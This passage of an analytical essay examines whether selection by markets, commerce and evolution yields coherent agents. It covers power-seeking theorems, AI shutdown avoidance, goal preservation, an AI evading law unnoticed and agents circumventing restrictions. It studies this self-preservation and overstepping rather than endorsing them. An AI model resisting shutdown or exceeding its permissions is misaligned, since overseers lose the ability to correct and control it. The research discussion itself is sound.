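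### How irrational traders survive

When markets are incomplete, a rational trader can lose to one with false beliefs. Suppose optimists bid up the price of the available assets. A rational trader sees that saving has become a bad deal, so she consumes more now. This is the best choice given her preferences, but her wealth shrinks while the optimists keep saving. Blume and Easley use such cases to show that the selection hypothesis can fail. Sandroni notes that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility, who follow Kelly's rule, keep an advantage even in incomplete markets, but this does not hold for rational traders in general.

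Economists have also tried to explain why markets contain so many *noise traders*, who act on moods, rumours or rules of thumb. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher average returns than rational ones by taking more risk. But a high average return doesn't ensure survival, since a gambler who stakes everything can have a high average return and still be ruined. In a second model, from 1991, overconfident traders come to dominate the market, but Blume and Easley object that the model sets prices independently of what traders do, so rational traders never get the chance to exploit the overconfident ones.

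*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a market in which disciplined traders coexist with heuristic traders, who trade by rule of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of heuristic traders, who in turn benefit from the liquidity and better prices that disciplined traders provide. Each type therefore does best when it is rare. In Zhang's numerical example, the market settles at 37.5% disciplined traders, and that share would rise only to 62.5% if AI made disciplined trading as cheap as heuristic trading. But these numbers are not based on data, and the heuristic traders survive largely because the model assumes they benefit from the presence of disciplined traders. Zhang also notes that if many traders used similar AI models and crowded into the same trades, the two types could begin to harm each other, and one type would then take over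 the whole market.

Diversity can also protect irrational investors. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) models a market in which every rational investor maximizes the chance of survival by holding the same diversified portfolio, so a bad enough crash destroys them all. Each irrational investor puts everything into one randomly chosen asset. Most of them fail sooner, but some happen to hold an asset that survives the crash.

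Likewise, the firms that maximize profit are not always the most likely to survive. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, a firm that maximizes expected payments to its owners never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that keeps more cash than its owners would like can be more likely to survive. Blume and Easley add that as capital flows toward efficient firms, prices change and can make less efficient firms more profitable, so the efficient firms may not survive either.

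Finally, a group of rational people may have no single utility function. Suppose one member of a household wants only bread and the other wants only wine. On Monday bread costs $2 and wine $1, and the bread-lover has $160 of the household's $180, so they buy 80 loaves and 20 bottles. On Tuesday the prices swap and so do the budgets, so they buy 20 loaves and 80 bottles. On each day they could have bought the other day's basket for $120. No utility function that always rises with more of both goods fits these purchases, even though each person spent all their money on the one good they wanted.

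They could still have done better. If the bread-lover had handed over $60 on Monday and received $60 back on Tuesday, each would have ended up with 30 more units of what they wanted. Complete markets allow all such deals, and the resulting allocation maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Blume and Easley use this fact in their proofs. So competition plus enough contracts can make a group look like one agent, much as Wentworth and Lorell argued about subagents. But the weights depend on how much wealth each member started with, so an observer can't work them out from the members' tastes alone.

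### Commercial pressure toward autonomous AI

Buyers and developers also select among AI systems, and some writers expect them to select for agency. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, much as Google Maps calculates the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete such tools. If human approval takes up half of a trading firm's decision time, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and rivals that don't wait for approval will beat it. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, the human partners at first made the computers stronger. From about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including errors as trivial as a misplaced click.

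Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from and how long to spend on a calculation gets more out of the same resources. An agent can also behave like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are already trying to build agents because their users want them.

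Both arguments are persuasive about autonomy, meaning acting without approval, but they support the convergence claim less directly. A trading program can buy and sell without anyone's approval while still operating within strict limits and pursuing a goal that its owner can quickly replace. Choosing one's own training data is also very different from choosing what to do in the world.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI systems. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has run its advertising well for a year. The company stops checking the results, then gives the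 AI vaguer instructions and a bank account, because competitors who do so save money. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it will tend to outcompete the other.

This scenario is hypothetical, and Hendrycks doesn't measure how strong the pressure is. The pressure favours systems that people adopt and keep, which is not quite the same as favouring coherence. Useful systems spread, but so do systems that only appear useful or are inconvenient to switch off. Hendrycks stresses that lions and AIs can behave as though they intend to spread without having that intention. A flattering assistant, for example, could become very common without pursuing anything outside the conversation.

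The best evidence on what organizations deploy suggests that they want agents with limited autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed developers of 86 AI agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the developers who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent. Yet 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 16 of the 20 teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the plan. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in an isolated test environment.

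These teams knowingly give up capability for control. Some keep running older models because a newer one would break a workflow that depends on the old one's behavior. Half of the 20 teams combine several models, such as a specialized chemistry model and a general one. So the product that competes in the market is often a combination of models, fixed rules and human reviewers. Its goal comes from the people who designed the workflow, and no single model has to represent that goal.

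The sample is clearly biased, because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and people who have deployed an agent are likely to think well of agents. The systems ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the step counts are a poor guide to what developers allow now. Defenders of the convergence claim can also argue that the developers' main problem was reliability, which suggests that developers will loosen the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues think developers may instead keep human oversight as a design choice.

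A simple calculation suggests the answer will vary by task. Suppose a human review costs $5 and catches every error. If an error costs $1,000, as a wrong insurance decision might, the review is worth paying for as long as the agent errs in more than one case in 200. If an error costs $20, as a dull advertisement might, the review is worth paying for only while the agent errs in more than one case in four. As models improved, companies would therefore stop using reviewers in advertising long before they stopped in insurance, and a law requiring human approval could keep the insurance reviewer in place indefinitely.

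## Predictable means without a definite end

An AI agent that takes its goal from whichever customer is using it may still be predictable in some ways. Whether the customer wants a flight booked or a database repaired, the agent will probably need access to some accounts and will have to keep running until it has finished. If nearly all goals require the same means, capable systems could be predictable in the means they choose even if their terminal goals are vague, short-lived or different in every system.

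### The same means for many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argued that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and that they will also try to avoid being harmed, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

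In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same things because those things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He combines it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Although nobody could guess that goal from the machine's intelligence, one could guess that it would prefer not to be switched off before it finished counting. Bostrom expects such predictions to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognize what serves their goals.

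Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that something would help an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it. The first doesn't imply the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly remarks that a billion dollars might be useful to him, but he isn't likely to spend his life trying to get it. So to predict what an agent will do, we need to know what it would sacrifice by pursuing the means and what else it could do.

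### One room or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory of when most goals favour the same action. A very small case contains the main idea. A robot stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to room A. The right door leads to a hall, from which the robot can enter room B, C or D. It stays forever in whichever room it enters, and each room pays a fixed reward per minute. Someone has set the four rewards by independent draws from one distribution, and the robot, which knows them, wants the highest average reward in the long run. Ignoring ties, each room is equally likely to be the best, so

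P(right door is optimal) = P(the best room is B, C or D) = 3/4.

The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues count cases instead of assuming probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four rooms. The highest reward is in A in 6 of them and behind the right door in the other 18. They say an action *tends* to be optimal if, for any starting rewards, it is the better choice in at least as many rearrangements as it is the worse one.

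"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in worlds with a finite number of states that are all visible to the agent, an action tends to be optimal if it leaves the agent more places to settle than another action does, and those places include a relabelled copy of the other action's. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most rearrangements of the rewards among states favour avoiding it when there are at least two other places to settle. For the same reason, most reward functions make it best for Pac-Man to avoid the ghost, even though few resemble the game's usual score.

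Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a position as roughly the reward an agent can expect from there on, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 1/2 in room A, where it has no choice of reward, and 3/4 in the hall, where it can pick the best of three, so going right counts as seeking power. However, they also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions.

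The robot must also be able to look past the hall. If it cares only about the next minute, it compares room A's reward with whatever the hall itself pays, and either is equally likely to be higher. Suppose it values each minute's reward at γ times the previous minute's, and all five rewards, including the hall's, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then goes right if A pays less than (1 − γ) × (hall) + γ × (best of B, C and D). An evenly spread reward falls below any number x between 0 and 1 with probability x, so

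P(right) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

This is 50% for a robot with no foresight, 62.5% at γ = 0.5, and close to 75% for a very patient one.

### Retargetable systems

Trained systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result doesn't require optimality. Any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function, is *retargetable* if rearranging the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For every setting that sends the robot left to room A, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D gives a setting that sends it right. No two of these swaps produce the same setting, so at least three times as many settings send it right as left. The argument also works for a robot that always seeks the worst room, but not for one that goes left whatever the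 rewards are.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it elsewhere. A method that explores well can learn to reach many other rooms, so most rewards would lead it out of the first. They speculate that more impressive training methods are generally more retargetable. If so, greater capability would make the means more uniform, which would support the convergence claim.

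But this uniformity doesn't require any system to have a lasting goal. If 1,000 robots each receive a permanent set of rewards, about 750 of them will go right. If a single robot receives new rewards every morning for 1,000 days, it will go right on about 750 of those days. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a procedure that ignores rewards and picks a final state at random, which also goes right three times in four. The procedure still has to be competent at reaching the state it picks. They compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

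With four rooms, an observer can recognize a robot with a lasting goal because it uses the same door every day. But if there are 999 rooms behind the right door, a robot with one lasting goal will almost certainly go right every day, and a robot with a new goal each morning will go right on about 999 days in 1,000. To tell them apart, an observer has to see which room they enter. The robot with the lasting goal returns to the same room every day, while the other returns to the previous day's room only about once in 1,000 days. The more widely useful a means is, the less an observer can learn about the end from its use. A kludge could go right just as regularly if nearly all its motivations led through that door.

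### Which goals are likely

These calculations assume that nothing favours room A in advance. If a designer wants the robot in room A and specifies the rewards correctly nine times in ten, the robot will turn right at most one time in ten. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their reply is stronger when there are many rooms, because a designer who gives A a high reward still fails if any of the 999 others accidentally has a higher reward.

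Gallow grants that an AI's desires are random but finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. He assumes that desires about different possible worlds are independent and symmetric around a common average. An agent making a one-off choice between two acts is then equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the case of the two doors, because the additional rooms make the right door more attractive only if the robot can choose among them later. If a trapdoor behind the right door instead dropped the robot into B, C or D at random, the robot would compare A's reward with the average of the other three, and under Gallow's assumptions either would be equally likely to be higher.

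Gallow accepts that agents with random desires are biased toward acts that allow more choices later, but argues that this isn't a bias toward survival. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Stopping ends the game, while playing leads to further choices, so the agent is more likely to play.

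This example works because Gallow lets the agent care about everything that happens, including how many rounds it plays. If it cared only about what it could do after the game, playing would only add risk. In a similar example from Turner and Tadepalli, four of five possible moves are fatal. A system with randomly assigned rewards for *moves* will probably die, whereas one with randomly assigned rewards for *where it ends up* will probably make the one safe move. The usual predictions about survival therefore depend on the system having goals about outcomes. Gallow thinks it wrong to assume such goals, because an AI that loves calculating pi might prefer not to stop to seize resources. Training that rewards end results may make goals about outcomes more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them.

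In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its utilities are fixed and don't favour any outcome in advance. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even run some risk to get there.

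Most real choices, however, open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can reliably predict which ones such agents will prefer. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out an outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. If good outcomes are worth 1 and bad ones 0, the best expected utilities are:

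| Position | Three good outcomes, one bad | One good outcome, three bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favour one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants a position that lets it veto an outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a position that lets it promote its favourite. An observer can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing which outcomes it likes, but must know how easy it is to please.

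Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, convergence may predict little. Some agents might also dislike seeking power in itself, but Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the balance would still favour power.

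Developers aren't that ignorant, though, because they train their systems on human text and correct their behaviour. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. A chat reply is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act, but it is some reason to doubt that trained goals resemble random draws, though Tarsney doesn't claim that they do.

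### Means for now and means for later

*Local means*, such as finishing the present task and avoiding interruption until then, require a goal only while the task lasts. Even a robot given new rewards every morning has a reason to stop someone from locking the hall before it reaches its room. Other means, such as guarding one's goals against change or preparing for later episodes, require a lasting goal. A taxi driver takes the main road out of town because most passengers' destinations lie that way, and this choice makes sense even if each destination matters only for one trip. But filling the tank at the end of the day makes sense only if he has a purpose beyond the trip he has just finished, such as earning a living.

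A lasting end here is one that extends far into the future, even if the system has held it only briefly. A robot whose goal is only about where it spends today loses nothing when someone replaces its rewards tomorrow. But if the goal is about where it spends every day from now on, the robot has a reason to prevent the replacement, even if it received the goal a minute ago. Giving a system a new goal for each task therefore removes the incentive to guard its goals only if each goal is also confined to its task. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future".

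Gallow finds guarding one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In his example, an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and if it changes its desires now, it will choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it will choose whichever of the two is better by those desires. There are therefore three possible outcomes: *a* with changed desires, *a* with present desires, and *b* with present desires. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or delete part of a goal that takes more storage than it is ever likely to be worth.

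In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because once an agent has given up a goal, it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. One reply is that AI systems may judge all future states by their present values. Such a system would expect a change of goals to make things worse, so it would have a reason to resist the change beforehand. The reply seems right for systems of that kind, but the convergence theorems don't establish whether training produces them.

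Researchers could test for a lasting end by letting a system do something that slightly sets back its current task and helps only in a later episode, such as saving its tools for the next day's task. A system whose goals end with the task has no reason to save them. If a system does save them, it might be repeating a habit that training rewarded, so researchers should also check whether it stops when it learns that someone will wipe the tools overnight.

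### What regular means could predict

If we know only that a system is capable, looks ahead, and has some goal about outcomes while its task lasts, we can expect it to collect free information, which Tarsney points out never reduces its options because it can ignore what it learns. We can also expect it to avoid irreversible steps until it has to choose, and to work around interruptions when that takes little effort. And we can expect many systems with unrelated goals to compete for the same resource, such as computing time, even if none of them has a goal that extends past the end of its own task.

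But he can't predict what the system will do with the options it gains. If it obtains a password to finish a repair, he can't tell whether it will keep the password afterwards. A goal limited to the repair gives it no reason to keep the password, but a lasting goal might. So an agent that gets around a restriction during a task, as some did in 2026, may have no aim beyond that task, though it can do serious damage before the task ends.

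## Whether natural selection produced fitness-maximizers

Natural selection has been running for more than three billion years, far longer than any other optimization process, so living things are a good place to look for the sharply defined agents that the convergence claim predicts. If organisms had a single goal, the most obvious candidate would be the quantity that selection tends to increase, which is roughly reproductive success. But an organism could also have a different single goal, or several motives that don't combine into one.

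### Inclusive fitness and the taste for sugar

A gene can spread by helping its carrier to have offspring, and also by helping the carrier's relatives, who are likely to have the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how to weigh the two. Suppose an act of help costs the helper c offspring and gives a relative b extra offspring. If r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, then in the simplest case a gene for helping spreads when

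rb > c.

An organism's *inclusive fitness* is the number of offspring it produces without help, plus the effect of its own help on the number of offspring its relatives produce, weighted by relatedness. A bird that gives up one chick so that its sister can raise three more increases its inclusive fitness, because its relatedness to its sister is 1/2, and 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. Making the same sacrifice for a cousin would reduce its inclusive fitness, because cousins are less closely related.

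Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, accept that selection favours designs with high inclusive fitness but deny that organisms pursue it. They call organisms *adaptation-executors* rather than fitness-maximizers. Selection on an individual's ancestors left it with a set of mechanisms, and these, together with what it now encounters, cause its behaviour. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, they would ask what appetite for salt people inherited and how it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs will give her more descendants. They think some of the mechanisms do pursue goals, but these are goals like staying warm or protecting an infant rather than fitness.

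In Read the Sequences, an online collection of his essays, Yudkowsky applies the idea to chocolate. Human taste buds are adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now have cheap chocolate. As long as sweet foods were scarce and nourishing, an observer couldn't have told a desire for sweetness from a desire for energy. Artificial sweeteners separate the two, much as moving the cheese did for the mouse. People buy them even though they supply almost no energy, often because they want the taste without it.

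Contraception separates sex from offspring in the same way. Someone whose terminal goal was inclusive fitness would use it only to time or space births so that more descendants survived, and would be eager to donate to a sperm or egg bank. Most people aren't like this. A defender could reply that the contraceptive pill went on sale only in 1960, too recently for selection to respond. Suppose a heritable disposition, such as a stronger wish for children, gives its carriers 10% more surviving offspring than other people. The ratio of carriers to others grows by 10% each generation, so the disposition needs about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to go from 1% of the population to half. Given that long, selection might well bring people's behavior back in line with fitness. But it would do so by strengthening a wish for children, which could also stop leading to offspring if, say, artificial companions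 came to satisfy it.

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, explain why selection works through substitutes for fitness, such as hunger and pain. An organism's fitness depends partly on what happens after its death, so it can't learn from the result. Hunger and pain give it feedback early enough to use. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that no computational system could contain the goal of maximizing fitness. That seems too strong, since a biologist understands the goal and could try to plan her life around it.

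One might also object that maximizing fitness and executing inherited mechanisms are the same behavior explained at two levels, just as Deep Blue pursued checkmate by executing instructions. But both descriptions of Deep Blue predict the same moves in any chess position, whereas the two descriptions of humans give different predictions whenever sweeteners or contraceptives are available. In those cases, the description based on inherited mechanisms predicts better.

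### The formal case for maximization

Biologists still predict a great deal by treating animals as if they maximized fitness. Grafen (2014), in *The formal darwinism project in outline*, tries to give this practice a mathematical basis. He connects equations for how gene frequencies change with optimization programmes, which specify the strategies open to an organism and the quantity it should maximize. One connection is that every individual follows the best available strategy if and only if selection causes no expected change in gene frequencies and no possible mutant could spread.

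This result is about strategies, so it would apply to a plant as well as to a person, and neither would need to represent fitness. It also describes a population at equilibrium but doesn't show that populations get there. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, point out that selection can't always establish the best type. Where malaria is common, for example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none or two. But if both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children will also have one copy.

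Sarkar (2014), in *Formal Darwinism*, objects that when the value of a trait depends on how common it is, selection typically doesn't maximize average fitness or anything closely related to it. Trees in a forest would all get the same light if they all stayed short. A taller mutant gets more, so its descendants take over, and eventually every tree puts wood into a tall trunk that gives it no advantage over the others. The objection works better against the idea that selection improves populations than against Grafen, because each tree may still be doing the best it can given its neighbours' height.

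Selection can even produce organisms that lose to their own ancestors. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes evolved yeast populations that were less fit than their ancestors. The cells carried a "killer" virus, which makes its host release a toxin, and the paper attributes the drop in fitness to selection among the viruses inside each cell as well as among the cells.

In a 2013 paper, Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson argued that inclusive fitness exists only when one can split an organism's reproductive success into separate contributions from separate acts, and that most evolutionary processes don't allow this. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose helping a sibling leaves the helper with 3 fewer offspring and the sibling with 4 more, and siblings who help each other each gain another 4. While helpers are rare, a helper's sibling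 is also a helper about half the time. A helper therefore gains 5 offspring half the time (4 + 4 − 3) and loses 3 the other half, for an average gain of 1. Non-helpers nearly always gain nothing, so helping spreads.

An animal that maximizes its own offspring plus half its sibling's will refuse to help a sibling that doesn't help, because helping would be worth −3 + 1/2 × 4 = −1. If its sibling makes the same calculation, both will go on refusing, although selection would replace them with helpers. A theorist can make the animals' choices match what selection favors by using a different utility function, in which each animal assumes that its sibling will copy its choice half the time, but this means choosing the utility function to fit the game.

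Defenders of inclusive fitness reply that Hamilton's rule remains exact in such cases if one defines costs and benefits as suitable averages over the whole population. Even then, the rule describes which genes spread and doesn't show that individual animals maximize anything. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, concludes that biologists probably shouldn't expect a universal maximization principle from theory alone. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

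Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) proposes that an organism can be treated as an agent with a goal only if its evolved traits have a *unity of purpose*, meaning that they all contribute to the same overall end. This is usually a good approximation, because a gene in a rabbit normally spreads only if the rabbit reproduces. But some genes can spread in other ways. The t haplotype, a stretch of DNA in house mice, gets into around 90% of a male carrier's offspring instead of the usual half, even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. It spreads at the expense of the mouse's other genes, so no single goal explains all of the mouse's traits.

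### Animals that choose inconsistently

Even if organisms don't pursue fitness, selection might have made their choices consistent. An animal that wastes food because it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't. Biologists have tested this by offering animals pairs of options and checking whether the choices fit a single ranking.

In the autumn of 1997, the biologist Thomas Waite offered raisins to 12 wild grey jays in a Canadian park. The birds had to hop into one of two wire-mesh tubes, and the larger rewards lay deeper inside, where a jay presumably feels more exposed to predators. Each bird made 50 choices between each pair of rewards:

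| Choice | Average share choosing the nearer reward | Range across birds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm or 2 at 42 cm | 71% | 56–86% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm or 3 at 56 cm | 82% | 72–100% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm or 3 at 56 cm | 48% | 32–60% |

If each reward had a fixed value, and the odds of choosing it depended on the ratio of the two values, the odds in the first two rows would multiply to give those in the third, and the birds would have taken the single raisin over the three about 92% of the time. Instead they showed no overall preference. This violates transitivity, but the preferences don't form a full circle, because no individual bird reliably preferred the three raisins once Waite corrected for the number of tests. Waite suggests that the jays might follow a simple rule of going deeper only when the extra reward is large. The invented route planner similarly ignored small differences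 in time but not large ones.

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports preferences that form a full circle in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Pooling results from worms with different tastes can produce such a pattern even if each worm's preferences are consistent, but the researchers ruled this out. They searched for a combination of doses that would produce the circle, so the experiment doesn't show how often worms encounter such a combination in soil.

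Irrelevant options also affect animals' choices. In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith found that adding a third option changed the animals' relative preference between the original two. Huneman and Martens describe a similar experiment on hummingbirds. Given two artificial flowers, the birds preferred the one with less variable nectar, but given three, they preferred the one with intermediate variability.

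Other animals choose very consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave male fruit flies a choice between females from different inbred strains, and the males' choices ranked ten strains in a single order. Males that followed this order also had more offspring. But a ranking doesn't show how an animal trades quality against quantity. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) tested this by varying both the amounts and kinds of food, and the worms chose as if they were maximizing a utility function. So the same species can look like a utility maximizer when choosing food but have cyclic preferences among smells.

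Choices may also be more consistent when more is at stake. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) reports that monkeys choosing between pairs of foods were more consistent when hungry than when full, and that some of the circular choices came from monkeys that had eaten enough. This fits Grace's argument that pressure toward coherence works mainly where mistakes are harmful. But a full monkey may also hardly care which food it gets, in which case circular choices can arise by chance.

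### Inconsistent choices that maximize survival

An animal's preferences may change with its condition. Someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards isn't inconsistent. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that hunger explained some of the effects of irrelevant options on animals' choices. Experimenters can't describe options to a bird, so they have to train it by repeated experience. If one set of options contains more food, a bird trained on it will be less hungry when tested.

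Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave starlings a choice between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. They also trained the birds with one of two inferior options, or decoys, one of which provided more food overall than the other. In six birds whose food intake the researchers did not adjust, the preference for the larger meal tended to be stronger with the decoy that provided less food (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). In another six, extra feeding cancelled the difference in intake, and the type of decoy had no detectable effect (p = 0.68). With so few birds, a real effect could have gone unnoticed. But feeding birds more or less also changed their preference when there were no decoys (p < 0.01), which makes hunger a convincing explanation for the difference between decoys.

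Future options can also matter. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that a strategy that maximizes fitness can violate transitivity because an option an animal doesn't choose now may insure it against bad luck later. Suppose a small bird has to survive two winter days and has stored enough food for one. Each time it finds food, it gets enough for another day. There are three patches where it can look:

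- A: no hawks, and a 25% chance of food
- B: a 20% chance that a hawk kills the bird, and otherwise a 60% chance of food
- C: a 20% chance that a hawk kills the bird, and otherwise a 90% chance of food

Only two patches are open, and they are the same two on both days. If the bird finds food on the first day, it can stay safely at home on the second. If it doesn't, it has to visit the open patch that gives it the best chance of eating and escaping the hawk, which is 25% at A, 48% at B and 72% at C. With A and B open, the bird's chance of surviving both days is

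- starting at A: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.61
- starting at B: 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.48) ≈ 0.63

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Open patches | Survival by first choice | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 61%, B 63% | B |
| B and C | B 71%, C 78% | C |
| A and C | A 79%, C 78% | A |

The best first choices form a cycle, even though the bird only maximizes its chance of survival. C is such a good fallback that the bird can try the safe patch first. If B is the only fallback, trying A first is too risky.

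In *Natural selection can favor 'irrational' behavior*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) modeled an animal whose choices are circular even though its condition doesn't change. Prey items appear and disappear and take different amounts of time to handle, so eating one means missing others. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis replies that such choices only seem to violate transitivity, because there are really more than three options. This also seems right for the winter bird, since visiting A with C as a fallback is a different option from visiting A with B as a fallback.

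Redescribing the options too freely would make any animal look consistent, like Shah's robot, so the explanation has to predict something in advance. Schuck-Paim and colleagues met this requirement by predicting that equalizing food intake would remove the effect. Waite built a model in which circular choices maximize food intake subject to errors, but he didn't claim that this was why his jays behaved as they did.

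*Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) discusses another, less flattering explanation. Selection favours rules according to how well they perform overall, so a rule that works well in the wild may perform badly in a laboratory. Tanya Latty, who studies the food choices of slime moulds, told Nature News that foraging animals rarely see all their options at once. They usually have to decide whether to eat something or keep looking, and may apply the same rule in an experiment that offers two foods side by side. Someone who knew the rule and its history could predict what such an animal would do, but knowing only that it was good at finding food would not be enough.

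### Evolution as a comparison for AI training

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky note that natural selection favored people who left more descendants, yet produced people who want sweet tastes. They expect AI training to have a similar result. An AI trained to score well on some measure needn't want a high score. It may want something that merely accompanied high scores during training, and nobody may be able to predict what that will be.

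Eli Tyre, another writer on AI risk, argued in 2024 that evolution did better than this with social status. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could hardly have made people pursue it. But people could recognize status, and many seek it skilfully in settings their ancestors never encountered. A teenager can work out within days what earns respect in an online game, then spend months pursuing it. This suggests that an optimization process can install a fairly abstract goal that carries over to new circumstances. It doesn't show that the process can install a goal of pursuing whatever it selects for, since status was only something that helped people have descendants. People may also have separate dispositions, such as enjoying praise and fearing ridicule, that usually lead them to seek status without it being a single goal.

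Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, differ too much for the comparison to be useful. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly, while selection changes only the genome, which influences how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Pope also argues that people who love ice cream learned to like it while growing up, so they resemble a second network trained on different data rather than ancestral humans in an unfamiliar environment. He concludes that they tell us little about how one trained network behaves when its circumstances change.

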